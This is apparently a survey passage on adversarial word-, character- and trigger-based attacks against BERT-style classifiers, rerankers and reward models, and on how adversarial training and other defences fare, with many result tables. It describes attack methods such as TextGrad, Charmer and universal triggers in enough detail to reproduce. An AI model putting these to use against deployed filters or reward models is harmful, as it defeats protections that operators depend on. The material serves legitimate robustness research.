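On AG News, GBDA cut an ordinary BERT model's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, and BERT-Attack cut it to 10.6%. BERT-Attack is a greedy attack that takes its substitutes from a masked language model, which is a model trained to fill in hidden words.

Because GBDA has no fixed perturbation set, a developer can't promise that a classifier will withstand every edit the attack might make. GBDA can replace any token with any other, subject to a penalty in the loss. In one published example, it changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", which contradicts the original.

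TextGrad, an attack by Hou and colleagues, chooses replacements from a list of candidates. A masked language model proposes the most likely tokens for each position, and the attack removes known antonyms and leaves function words alone. It then assigns a probability z_i to changing position i and a probability u_ij to putting candidate j there if that position changes. Unlike TextFooler, TextGrad adjusts the choice of positions and words together, so it can find a pair of replacements that work only in combination.

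At each step, the attack treats the current values of z and u as probabilities, draws 20 real texts from them, and averages the gradients computed on those texts. It moves z and u along that average, then pulls them back within limits that allow changes to at most a quarter of the tokens. After 20 steps, it draws 20 more texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the classifier. If none does, it starts again from different values, up to ten times.

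TextGrad's loss combines two terms. The attack term is the gap between the classifier's score for its original label and its highest score for any other label. It drops to zero once the label flips. The fluency term is

$$\sum_i z_i \sum_j u_{ij}\,\big(\ell(s_{ij})-\ell(x_i)\big)$$

where ℓ(x_i) measures how unlikely the language model finds the original token at position i, and ℓ(s_ij) does the same for candidate j. An unlikely substitute raises the total in proportion to its chance of being used. Since the attack term vanishes after a success, the remaining steps go into making the altered text more natural.

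Much of TextGrad's strength comes from its thorough search, which uses restarts and repeated sampling. Against an ordinary BERT model on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it succeeded on 93.5% of texts. Its success rate fell to 90.3% without restarts. When repeated sampling was also removed, it fell to 78.3%, below TextFooler's 82.8%.

### BERT trained on TextFooler

Hou and colleagues trained BERT on examples that TextFooler generated from SST-2, then tested the resulting model against six attacks. One of the attacks, BBA, uses a statistical model of past queries to decide which replacement to try next.

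| Attack | Source of substitutes | Success on ordinary BERT | Success on BERT trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonym embeddings | 82.8% | 43.6% |
| BBA | Same as TextFooler | 86.0% | 65.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 86.4% | 76.4% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| GBDA | Whole vocabulary | 85.7% | 79.7% |
| TextGrad | Masked language model | 93.5% | 81.8% |

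Training on TextFooler lowered the success rate of all six attacks, so some robustness transferred. But the rate fell 39 points for TextFooler itself and only 6 to 12 points for the four attacks that draw substitutes from other sources.

The BBA row is the most informative, because BBA draws on the same candidate words as TextFooler and differs mainly in how it searches them. BBA beat TextFooler by three points on ordinary BERT and by 22 on the trained model. Training reduced TextFooler's success by 39 points, but BBA's by only about half as much. It had apparently taught BERT to resist the way TextFooler searches the candidates, while leaving many errors elsewhere in the same set. In this case, saying that "the attack was simply stronger" doesn't adequately defend the training, because the training had covered the words that BBA used.

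The reply is stronger for TextGrad, which uses candidate words that training with TextFooler never included. Human readers also confirmed the original label for only 43.5% of a sample of TextGrad's successes, so 81.8% is too high an estimate of real errors.

### Six models hardened in other ways

The same researchers tested six versions of BERT hardened by other methods. Two methods added altered texts to the training data, and four, including PGD and FreeLB, perturbed the embeddings. On SST-2, TextFooler still succeeded on 72.0% to 83.5% of texts, compared with 82.8% for ordinary BERT. TextGrad succeeded on at least 89% against all six. An overly small limit on the size of the perturbation (ε) doesn't explain the results for PGD and FreeLB, because Hou and colleagues removed that limit for both, as Li and colleagues had recommended.

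TextGrad's lead over TextFooler comes more from its better search than from its new candidate words and looser filters. A control attack called Greedy helps to separate these effects, because it takes TextGrad's candidate words but chooses among them by greedy search. Against the PGD-trained model, TextFooler succeeded on 74.3% of texts, Greedy on 80.8% and TextGrad on 89.0%. Against FreeLB, the figures were 72.0%, 78.6% and 92.2%. The new words and looser filters thus account for about six and a half percentage points in each case, and the better search adds another eight against PGD and nearly fourteen against FreeLB.

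A model trained with ASCC shows a sign of gradient masking. ASCC trains on the worst-case blend of the embeddings of each word's synonyms. GBDA, which uses gradients, succeeded on only 27.7% of texts against this model, while TextFooler, which does not use them, succeeded on 83.5%. Testing with GBDA alone would have made the defence look strong. TextGrad also uses gradients, but it succeeded on 92.0%. This may be because GBDA computes its gradients on blended embeddings, which ASCC trains a model to resist, while TextGrad computes them on real texts.

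Hardening helped even less on RTE, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. TextGrad succeeded on 71.9% of texts against ordinary BERT, but its success rate was higher against four of the six hardened models, reaching 87.0%. The test set has only 277 sentence pairs, so a gap of a few points may be chance, but the RTE results still give no evidence that those four methods helped.

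### Looser limits and different words

The six attacks on the TextFooler-trained model differ in candidate words, filters and search all at once. A study by Yoo and Qi makes these differences easier to separate. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar pre-trained model, on their own fast attack, A2T, and measured attack success rates on 1,000 test texts from each of four data sets. They also built A2T-MLM, which keeps A2T's search but takes its substitutes from a masked language model. For attacks developed by others, they used the software library released in *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which included implementations of 16 published attacks. The results for BERT on IMDB were as follows.

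| Attack | Source of substitutes | Success on ordinary BERT | Success on BERT trained on A2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | Synonym embeddings | 42.9% | 12.7% |
| A2T-MLM | Masked language model | 76.6% | 61.7% |
| TextFooler | Synonym embeddings | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 60.5% | 46.7% |
| PWWS | WordNet, a dictionary database | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| PSO | HowNet, another such database | 43.8% | 16.5% |

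TextFooler draws its replacement words from the same embeddings as A2T, so it is mainly a looser version of the attack used in training. A2T considers the 20 nearest words and TextFooler the 50 nearest. A2T also requires similarity scores of 0.8 for the word and 0.9 for the whole text. It can change at most 10% of the words, while TextFooler has no cap. In the twelve-word review about characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations", TextFooler changed three words, but A2T could have changed only one.

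TextFooler's 66.0% success rate doesn't by itself contradict a claim about edits within the limits that A2T training covered, because most of the altered texts TextFooler can produce fall outside those limits. A2T's 12.7% success rate does count against such a claim, because all of its successful edits stay within them. The trained model classified 94.5% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, so its accuracy under A2T was about 82.5%. This is a real gain against a narrow set of edits, and the model achieved it even though A2T had 2,000 queries per text in testing, compared with 200 in training.

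A2T-MLM is a cleaner test of different words because it keeps A2T's 10% cap, sentence filter and search. On IMDB, training on A2T lowered A2T-MLM's success rate by 14.9 percentage points, about half the 28.3-point reduction from training directly on A2T-MLM. The share was about a third on short film reviews (MR), a quarter on Yelp reviews, and only 3% on SNLI, where the classifier has to decide how two sentences are logically related. On SNLI, A2T-MLM succeeded on 77.9% of texts before A2T training and 76.7% after it, while direct training lowered the rate to 37.1%. How far robustness transfers to new words therefore depends heavily on the task.

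The protection from A2T training can transfer to attacks that draw substitute words from a different source. PSO uses HowNet, which A2T does not, yet its success rate on IMDB fell almost as much as A2T's. PSO was already a fairly weak attack there, perhaps because it improves a whole population of altered texts at once and the limit of 5,000 queries may have been tight for long reviews. On MR, where reviews are a sentence long, PSO's success rate fell only from 81.6% against ordinary BERT to 73.2% after A2T training.

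Some of the apparent transfer may come from training on more varied text rather than from training on attacks. As a control, Yoo and Qi trained models on about the same number of extra texts made without any attack. One method, SSMBA, corrupts a text and lets a language model repair it. On IMDB, this reduced A2T-MLM's success against BERT from 76.6% to 59.6%, slightly lower than A2T training did. With RoBERTa the gap was larger, at 57.0% for SSMBA and 69.8% for A2T. More varied text was therefore enough to produce all the protection against A2T-MLM that A2T training gave on IMDB. SSMBA did not do as well on the other data sets, and on MR it made RoBERTa easier to attack. Yoo and Qi didn't report SSMBA's results against TextFooler, BAE, PWWS or PSO, so we can't tell how much of the transfer to those attacks has the same cause.

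### Where training did nothing

Yoo and Qi write that their two forms of adversarial training lowered the success of the four outside attacks "in all but five cases" out of 64. But in the 32 cases with A2T training, success fell by more than ten points in only nine. Seven of those were on IMDB, and the other two were PSO attacks on Yelp.

On MR and Yelp, A2T training made little difference to TextFooler's success rate against BERT, which fell from 91.6% to 90.6% on MR and rose from 55.9% to 57.9% on Yelp. With 1,000 test texts, neither change is clearly different from zero. The MR result is what one would expect given A2T's cap of a tenth of the words, which is one or two in a short sentence, while TextFooler can change many more. The cap is a poor explanation for the Yelp result because Yelp reviews are much longer.

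In one case, training on A2T-MLM made a classifier more vulnerable to another attack. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%, too large a difference to be explained by the choice of test texts. With RoBERTa it fell slightly, from 74.5% to 71.7%, so the harm may be specific to BERT or to those training runs. Either way, training on one attack can leave a classifier more exposed to another, and a developer would find this out only by testing with the other attack.

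### Old examples and fresh attacks

A developer can also test a retrained model on adversarial examples that fooled the original model. Yoo and Qi tested the A2T-trained model on 1,000 examples that had fooled ordinary BERT. On IMDB and Yelp, it classified over 70% of them correctly for each of the six attacks used to make them. The table compares the retrained model's accuracy on old TextFooler examples with the share of new TextFooler attacks that failed.

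| Data set | Old TextFooler examples classified correctly | Fresh attacks that failed, ordinary BERT | Fresh attacks that failed, A2T-trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% | 15.0% | 34.0% |
| Yelp | 87.2% | 44.1% | 42.1% |
| MR | 57.6% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| SNLI | 42.0% | 2.5% | 7.8% |

On Yelp, the trained model corrected 87.2% of the old errors but was no harder to fool. One likely reason is that TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so its examples tend to lie just past the old model's decision boundary. Any retraining moves that boundary a little and puts many of them back on the right side. A fresh attack can then usually produce examples that cross the new boundary. The same may have happened to the LSTM that learned its 1,000 adversarial examples without becoming harder to attack.

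Even undefended models resist most adversarial examples made for a different model. Hou and colleagues swapped TextFooler's examples among undefended versions of three related models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The attack succeeded on 69% to 83% of texts against the model it targeted, but on only 21% to 38% against the others. A defended model's high score on examples made for another model would therefore be little evidence that its defence works, unless a second, newly trained undefended model scored much lower on the same examples.

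### Retraining on the winning attack

After TextGrad succeeded against the TextFooler-trained model, Hou and colleagues used TextGrad itself for training. They also tried a variant with TRADES, a training loss that balances accuracy on original texts against stable predictions on altered ones. The figures below are accuracies on SST-2, and the last four columns show accuracy under attack.

| Training | Unaltered texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE | TextGrad |
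|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 6.0% |
| On TextFooler | 88.2% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% | 16.0% |
| On TextGrad | 80.4% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% | 50.6% |
| On TextGrad, with TRADES | 81.5% | 35.5% | 32.0% | 39.4% | 55.9% |

BERT's accuracy under TextGrad was 16.0% after TextFooler training and 50.6% after TextGrad training. The test attack was stronger than the training attack, using 20 steps and up to ten restarts instead of five steps and one restart. TextGrad's success against the TextFooler-trained model therefore showed that TextFooler approximates the worst case poorly, not that BERT is unable to learn to resist TextGrad.

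But the model trained on TextGrad was less accurate under the older attack, TextFooler, at 33.9% compared with 49.7% for the model trained on TextFooler. A developer who always trains on the current strongest attack and drops the previous one could repeatedly make the model more vulnerable to earlier attacks.

The lowest figure in each row is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy against all the attacks together, and it rises from 6.0% to 16.0%, then to 27.6% and 32.0%. In the last two rows it comes from BERT-Attack, which neither model had seen in training. Counting the texts that withstand every attack would probably give lower figures, but Hou and colleagues don't report that count. Even so, the rise gives some reason to doubt that each round of training only moves the weakness somewhere else.

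Training on TextGrad's edits raised the error rate on unaltered texts, which are most of what a classifier sees in ordinary use, from 6.9% to 19.6%. Some of the added errors may come from mislabelled training examples. If TextGrad turns a favourable sentence into an unfavourable one and the developer trains on it under the original label, the model learns the wrong label. Yoo and Qi suspected the same problem with A2T-MLM, whose substitutes also come from a masked language model. Training BERT on A2T-MLM lowered accuracy on unaltered SNLI texts from 90.3% to 87.9%, while training on A2T, which chooses synonyms more strictly, left it at 90.2%. Stricter substitutes might therefore avoid some of the loss, but training would then again leave out many of the edits that TextGrad can make.

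Whether attack and retraining must continue forever depends on why each new attack succeeds. If all the attacks search the same fixed, finite perturbation set, each better search brings training closer to the true worst case. Training then approaches a best possible result, although the model may still make errors on new texts when it gets there. If each attack adds new words or loosens the limits, the set grows, and training on the last attack offers no guarantee against the next. Both kinds of attack succeeded in the experiments. BBA beat the TextFooler-trained model with TextFooler's own candidates, while BERT-Attack and TextGrad used new ones.

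Yoo and Qi (2021) and Hou and colleagues (2022) tested defended models that are small by current standards, so their percentages may not hold for the much larger language models that developers can now use as classifiers. Researchers have kept producing attacks of the same general kind. In June 2026, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* introduced GAversary, a genetic algorithm that replaces words with near neighbours in an embedding space, much like the 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

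An experiment could separate the two explanations by training one model on all the candidate words from synonym embeddings, dictionaries and masked language models, then attacking it with a search method that was not used in training but draws only on those words. If the new attack still succeeded easily, the problem would be how training approximates the worst case. If it failed while attacks using other words succeeded, the problem would be that the perturbation set was too narrow. Neither Yoo and Qi nor Hou and colleagues trained on more than one attack at a time.

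## Kinds of edit that training did not cover

All the attacks in those experiments replaced words or pieces of words. An attacker can also misspell a word, split it with a space, or add unrelated text. If a classifier trained only on synonym substitutions fails against such an attack, the cause may be adversarial training itself or the developer's choice of perturbation set.

A model could satisfy the training objective perfectly for synonyms and still misread every typo, which suggests that such failures come from the developer's choice of edits to train on. A certified defence has the same limitation, because its proof covers only a stated set of edits. The developer can respond by adding typos to S(x) and training again.

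Adding more kinds of edit to training makes the search for attacks take longer, and it may lower accuracy elsewhere, as training on TextGrad did. The set of edits may also never be complete, since nobody can list every edit that leaves a text's label unchanged. How serious the problem is therefore depends on how much protection each added kind of edit brings, and on how much it slows the search and lowers accuracy.

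### An attack on single characters

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, an attack that changes one character at a time. The paper measures the size of a change by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo" and 2 from "Haloo".

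A text of 100 characters has 201 places for an edit, counting the 100 characters and the 101 gaps before, between and after them. An alphabet of 55 characters allows up to 11,256 single edits and nearly 130 million ways to make two in a row. Charmer searches them greedily. It puts a space at each of the 201 places in turn (or removes one that is already there) and records the classifier's loss. At the 20 places with the highest loss, it then tries deletion and every character in the alphabet, and keeps whichever of the 1,120 altered texts has the highest loss. If the label hasn't flipped, Charmer ranks the places again on the altered text and makes another edit. It stops after 10 edits, or 20 on AG News, where the texts are longer.

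On AG News, Charmer fooled an ordinary ALBERT model on 97.13% of texts with an average of 2.45 edits, while TextFooler fooled it on 76.22% and changed an average of 46.5 characters. A larger model gave little protection. A faster version of Charmer succeeded on 93.5% to 97.1% of texts from three data sets against Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model prompted to act as a classifier.

A cap on queries would not stop this faster version, which tries new characters only at the top-ranked place. It needs about 257 queries per edit on a 100-character text. Against BERT on SST-2, it succeeded on every text, using an average of 1.74 edits, or roughly 450 queries. The cap that Li and colleagues proposed would allow about 1,000 queries for a 100-character sentence.

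An edit of only a few characters can change the correct label. In one of Charmer's published successes, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the attack changed "not able to be searched" to "Got able to be searched". A reader may guess that "Got" should be "not", but the correct answer depends on that word.

### Training on words and training on characters

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with TRADES, a loss that balances accuracy against stable predictions. They used Charmer as the training attack in five runs and TextGrad in another five. Charmer could make only one edit, both in training and in the test below.

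| Training | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Success of Charmer, one edit | Success of TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| On Charmer | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| On TextGrad | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training on character edits cut the success of character attacks by more than two thirds but did nothing against word replacement. Training on word edits made TextFooler less successful but gave no protection against typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that training on word edits made the model more vulnerable to typos, but the evidence is weak, because the success of typo attacks rose by only 3.3 points and varied by about 4.9 points between runs.

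Accuracy under attack changed more. Calculated from the success rate, accuracy under a one-character attack fell from about 33% after ordinary training to 26% after training on TextGrad's word edits. More than half of that drop comes from reviews that the TextGrad-trained model gets wrong without any attack.

An attacker who can choose between the two attacks would pick the more damaging one. Accuracy under TextFooler was about 4% after both ordinary training and training on Charmer, so the character-trained model is no safer against this attacker than an undefended one. The word-trained model does better, with an accuracy of at most about 23%. The researchers did not report a model trained on both attacks, which would have tested whether BERT can learn to resist both at once.

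Even so, the large gain against Charmer suggests that BERT had failed on typos because it hadn't been trained on them. Training against Charmer lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by about five points. The test used the same attack as the training and the same limit of one edit, so we can't tell from it how the model would do against ten edits or a different search.

### A spelling corrector and its restrictions

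Researchers had tended to think character attacks were easy to stop, partly because of a defence that does not retrain the classifier. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a second neural network in front of the classifier to guess the intended words.

This word recogniser receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" give it the same input. It also uses the surrounding words, and it was trained on reviews whose words the developers had corrupted at random. For a word outside its 10,000-word vocabulary, it can pass the word on unchanged, use a larger recogniser trained on more reviews, or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

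Replacing every unknown word with the neutral word "a" protected BERT best, although the larger recogniser got fewer words wrong (6.9% compared with 10.6%). Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to lower sensitivity, their term for the share of an attacker's edits that produce distinct inputs for the classifier. Using "a" for every unknown word leaves the attacker fewer different inputs to try.

A single well-chosen edit lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack only to 47.0%, while the recogniser and the neutral word raised it to 75.0%. After two edits, the adversarially trained model was less accurate than the undefended one, at 20.2% compared with 24.6%. Pruthi and colleagues observed that the adversarially trained model had learned its training examples but did not resist attacks on new words.

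Training and testing used the same kinds of edit, so a narrow perturbation set can't explain this failure, but the training method might. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained model in rounds, adding a random selection of successful attacks each time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer throughout training, and accuracy under a one-character attack rose from about 33% to 69%. They probably also had more data, since the usual benchmark version of these reviews includes labelled phrases, while Pruthi and colleagues used only whole sentences. The two tests allow different edits, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the second result makes it hard to argue that adversarial training can't work against typos.

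The recogniser's success depended on where the attacker could make changes. Pruthi and colleagues allowed edits only to the inner letters of words of at least four letters, and excluded very common words. They based this on research showing that people can read jumbled words if the first and last letters stay in place. In a small check, human readers found that 48 of 50 attacked reviews had kept their sentiment.

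Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer against this defence with similar restrictions, then lifted them one at a time. They did the same for a defence by Jones and colleagues (2020), which groups words that look alike and gives the classifier one code for each group. The table shows attack success rates on SST-2.

| What Charmer may do | Word recogniser | Shared codes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to all restrictions | 70.3% | 1.0% |
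| Also change words under four letters | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Also change the same word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Also change last letters | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Also change first letters | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Also use characters other than lowercase letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Ignore all restrictions | 100% | 100% |

Edits that added a space were especially effective. When Charmer changed "charming" to "ch rming", the word recogniser converted it to "cold running" and passed this fluent but wrong phrase to the classifier.

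Part of the damage to the recogniser comes from the number of edits. Charmer could make up to ten edits and succeeded on 70.3% of texts even within the restrictions. Pruthi and colleagues tested only one or two edits, and their figures imply a success rate of about 23% after two.

Attacks that ignore these stated restrictions don't refute the defence's claim, but they show that it covers much less than a spam filter needs. The research on jumbled letters is about whether people can recognise each word, whereas someone reading a film review can miss a word entirely and still know whether the reviewer liked the film. Neither defence is a form of adversarial training, so the results are more informative about narrow perturbation sets than about that method. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training the more promising protection against character attacks.

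### Phrases that work on almost any text

Some attacks leave the original text intact and put something in front of it. A universal trigger is a short phrase that changes a classifier's label on most texts it is added to. The attacker uses the model's gradients to find the phrase once and can then give it to people who have no access to the model. An early trigger, "zoning tapping fiennes", caused positive film reviews to be classified as negative.

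In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for more natural-sounding trigger phrases. They kept only phrases with common part-of-speech sequences and penalised those to which a language model assigned low probability. They then repeatedly found a new trigger that made a sentiment classifier label negative reviews as positive, added it to training reviews, and retrained the classifier.

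In the best of three settings, every training review carried a trigger. After 100 rounds, accuracy under attack had risen from 3.0% to 48.8%, and accuracy without a trigger from 82.5% to 83.9%. When the original reviews were kept in the training data, accuracy under attack was 32.9%, and accuracy without a trigger fell to about 78%.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Arockiaraj and colleagues measured accuracy only on negative reviews, whose label the trigger was supposed to flip. A model that had just become more likely to answer "negative" would do better on this test, and they don't report how the trained model did on positive reviews. Some triggers also make the true label less clear, since a positive review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" gives a human reader contradictory evidence too.

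They also read the remaining errors and found no specific pattern. The model misclassified "The lower your expectations, the more you 'll enjoy it" both before and after training, but misclassified "it has all the excitement of eating" followed by an unknown word only before training. They print only three reviews of each kind, so a pattern could easily have escaped notice.

Arockiaraj and colleagues suggest that the original weakness came from the data rather than the model, because training on triggers improved the results. They borrow this reasoning from Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), who fine-tuned models on a few examples from tests that the models had failed. If a model then does well on those tests, its original training data probably lacked such examples. In those experiments, fine-tuning helped with negation but hardly with spelling errors. The result for triggers is mixed, because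 the trained classifier still mislabels about half of the attacked reviews.

### Can one model resist several kinds of edit?

A developer who wants protection against both typos and synonyms can train on both. With k perturbation sets S₁ to S_k, one option is to minimise the loss under whichever attack does the most damage to each text:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{i\le k}\;\max_{x'\in S_i(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

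A model can be trained against several kinds of edit by using the attack with the highest loss for each text, or by using every attack on every text and averaging the losses. Both methods leave out texts that combine two kinds of edit. If a review has 1,000 versions with a synonym and 10,000 with a typo, training covers 11,000 versions, but about 10 million have one of each.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used a simple statistical model of data to prove that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. The argument can be restated for reviews. Suppose each review has a verdict line, "recommended" or "not recommended", that matches the reviewer's opinion 90% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak clues in its wording. Each clue is a number that averages 0.03 in positive reviews and −0.03 in negative ones,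 with random noise of about 1. Adding up the clues gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

A classifier that relies on the clues withstands an attacker who can reverse the verdict line. It almost always fails against an attacker who can't change that line but can shift every clue by 0.06. A classifier that relies on the verdict line is still right 90% of the time when the clues shift, but only 10% of the time when the verdict is reversed.

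No classifier, however it is trained, can average more than 50% accuracy over both attacks. A positive review with shifted clues usually says "recommended" and has the wording of a negative review, and so does a negative review with a reversed verdict. The two kinds of altered review have exactly the same statistical distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

This argument has a gap when applied to text classifiers. It needs altered texts that look the same but have different true labels. If the true label is whatever a reader would conclude from the altered text, identical texts must have the same label, so at least one of the attacks changed the label and was not valid. The reader's own rule then gives the right answer under all valid attacks. Training against several of them could still fail in practice because the model is too small, there is too little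 data or the search is too weak, but the proof doesn't show that it must fail. The proof applies more directly when the label comes from something outside the text, such as the star rating a reviewer gave.

Tramèr and Boneh also trained image classifiers against several kinds of change at once, and none did as well as models trained against each kind alone. Only experiments can show how large this practical drawback is for text.

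### Combined training in search and reward models

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran such an experiment on models that score texts. Retrievers find passages relevant to a search query, rerankers put those passages in a better order, and reward models rate a chatbot's answers. These models give each text a number instead of one of a fixed set of labels, so they are not classifiers. An attack on a ranking succeeds when an irrelevant passage is ranked first, so the percentages below don't apply to spam filters or sentiment models.

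Tamber and colleagues attacked the models by editing existing text and by inserting new text. The edits were simple manipulations (typos and repeated, deleted or swapped words), token replacements guided by gradients, and replacements proposed by a masked language model. The insertions were an unrelated sentence or the search query itself. They trained models on several of these attacks, separately and together, and also on PGD shifts of the embeddings. The results for rerankers follow.

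| Training | Simple manipulations | Gradient-guided replacements | Language-model replacements | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Simple manipulations | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided replacements | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| PGD on embeddings | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Insertions | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
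| All four together | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

The columns define success differently. An editing attack succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to first place, while an inserted sentence succeeds if it raises a relevant passage's score at all. Most of the editing attacks succeed because they had up to 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues warn against taking these high rates as proof that training failed, and they also count the steps an attacker needs. For gradient-guided replacements, the average rose from 62 steps to 178 after training on that attack, counting each failure as 512 steps.

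Training on one kind of edit gave some protection against other edits but almost none against insertions. Training on insertions nearly eliminated successful insertions but made rerankers slightly easier to fool with edits. In reward models, by contrast, training on insertions reduced the success rate of simple manipulations from 93.3% to 85.0%. Whether robustness transfers between attacks therefore depends on the model as well as the attacks.

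Combined training was usually the best overall, but the combined reranker was more vulnerable to gradient-guided replacements than the reranker trained only on them. These attacks succeeded on 94.5% of attempts against the combined reranker and 88.3% against the other. The combined reward model was less vulnerable than the models trained on a single attack. Simple manipulations succeeded 62.7% of the time against it, compared with 67.0% against the model trained only on them, and gradient-guided replacements succeeded 64.7% of the time, compared with 68.3%. Some of this advantage may come from harder training, because Tamber and colleagues took some of the combined model's settings from the stronger versions of each method.

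Combined training did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. The rerankers' average score on standard search tests rose from 61.5 to 62.4, and the reward models' average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. Accuracy fell much further, by more than 11 points, when Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on TextGrad. Tamber and colleagues' training penalises an altered text only if it scores higher than the original, a requirement that may be easier to meet than keeping a label fixed under heavy rewriting.

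None of the models trained on replacements proposed by a language model, so an attack that uses them shows how well training on four other methods prepares a model for a new one. That training barely changed the attack's success rate, which fell from 93.8% to 92.4% for rerankers and from 99.3% to 97.0% for reward models. The average number of steps the attack needed rose more, from 88 to 116 for rerankers and from 49 to 83 for reward models. Some of these successes may not be errors, since a passage can become relevant after enough of its words have changed.

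## Comparisons of many defences under the same attacks

Hou and colleagues ran TextFooler against hardened BERT models, as did Yoo and Qi, but the two groups used different data sets and set different limits on the attacker, so their training methods cannot be ranked from the results. Li and colleagues built their benchmark to allow such a ranking. They ran eleven defences against three attacks, with BERT as the base model throughout and the same limits on every attack.

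Nine of the eleven defences are forms of adversarial training. Two of these, plain augmentation and MixADA, add altered texts to the training data, and MixADA also trains on blends of examples. Five shift the embeddings: PGD, FreeLB, FreeLB++ (the benchmark's own version of FreeLB), TAVAT (which limits the shift for each word separately) and InfoBERT (which also discourages the model from keeping information not needed to predict the label). The other two, ASCC and DNE, blend the embeddings of synonyms.

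The remaining defences, SAFER and RanMASK, classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the answers. SAFER swaps in random synonyms, and RanMASK hides random words. Both come with mathematical guarantees, but the benchmark measures only how well they resist actual attacks.

The three attacks are TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which mixes near-synonyms with misspellings. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from AG News and 1,000 from IMDB, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

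### Four limits on the attacker

Each altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, as measured by a neural network. A higher threshold would help the defender by ruling out more candidates. But such a network can give a high score to a text whose meaning has been reversed, and the benchmark counts every such edit as a success for the attacker.

The attacker could choose among 50 substitutes for each word. Li and colleagues raised this number until BERT's accuracy under attack almost stopped falling, so a longer list would hardly help an attacker. The limit is generous to the attacker, since they admit that the 50 words may not all be synonyms. A2T, by comparison, considers only 20 substitutes per word.

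The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item (about 13 of an average 44) and 10% of those in an IMDB review (about 20 of an average 208). This limit favours the defender. Without it, some attacks will change every word in a sentence if necessary, which Li and colleagues consider too difficult for any defence to resist.

The cap of 50 queries per word hardly affects the three attacks that Li and colleagues ran. A greedy attack replaces each word at most once, so it rarely needs more than about 50 queries per word. On AG News, TextFooler averaged 317 queries against ordinary BERT, and no attack averaged more than 662 against any defence.

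The cap does affect attacks that revise their earlier choices. Li and colleagues tried PSO and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, found them slow and weak under the cap, and left them out. The benchmark therefore tests defences only against greedy search, which probably favours defenders more than the cap does. BBA's success against the TextFooler-trained BERT showed that a better search can matter a great deal. Tamber and colleagues gave their attacks a much larger budget because they found that a small one can make models look more robust than they are.

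Li and colleagues restricted the defenders too, requiring any synonym list a defence used to be built from different word embeddings than the attackers used, since a real developer can't know the attacker's list. Augmentation had an advantage because making its training examples requires knowing the attack in advance.

### The ranking

The figures below are accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Defence | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: TextBugger | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: TextBugger | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
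|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
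| ASCC | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
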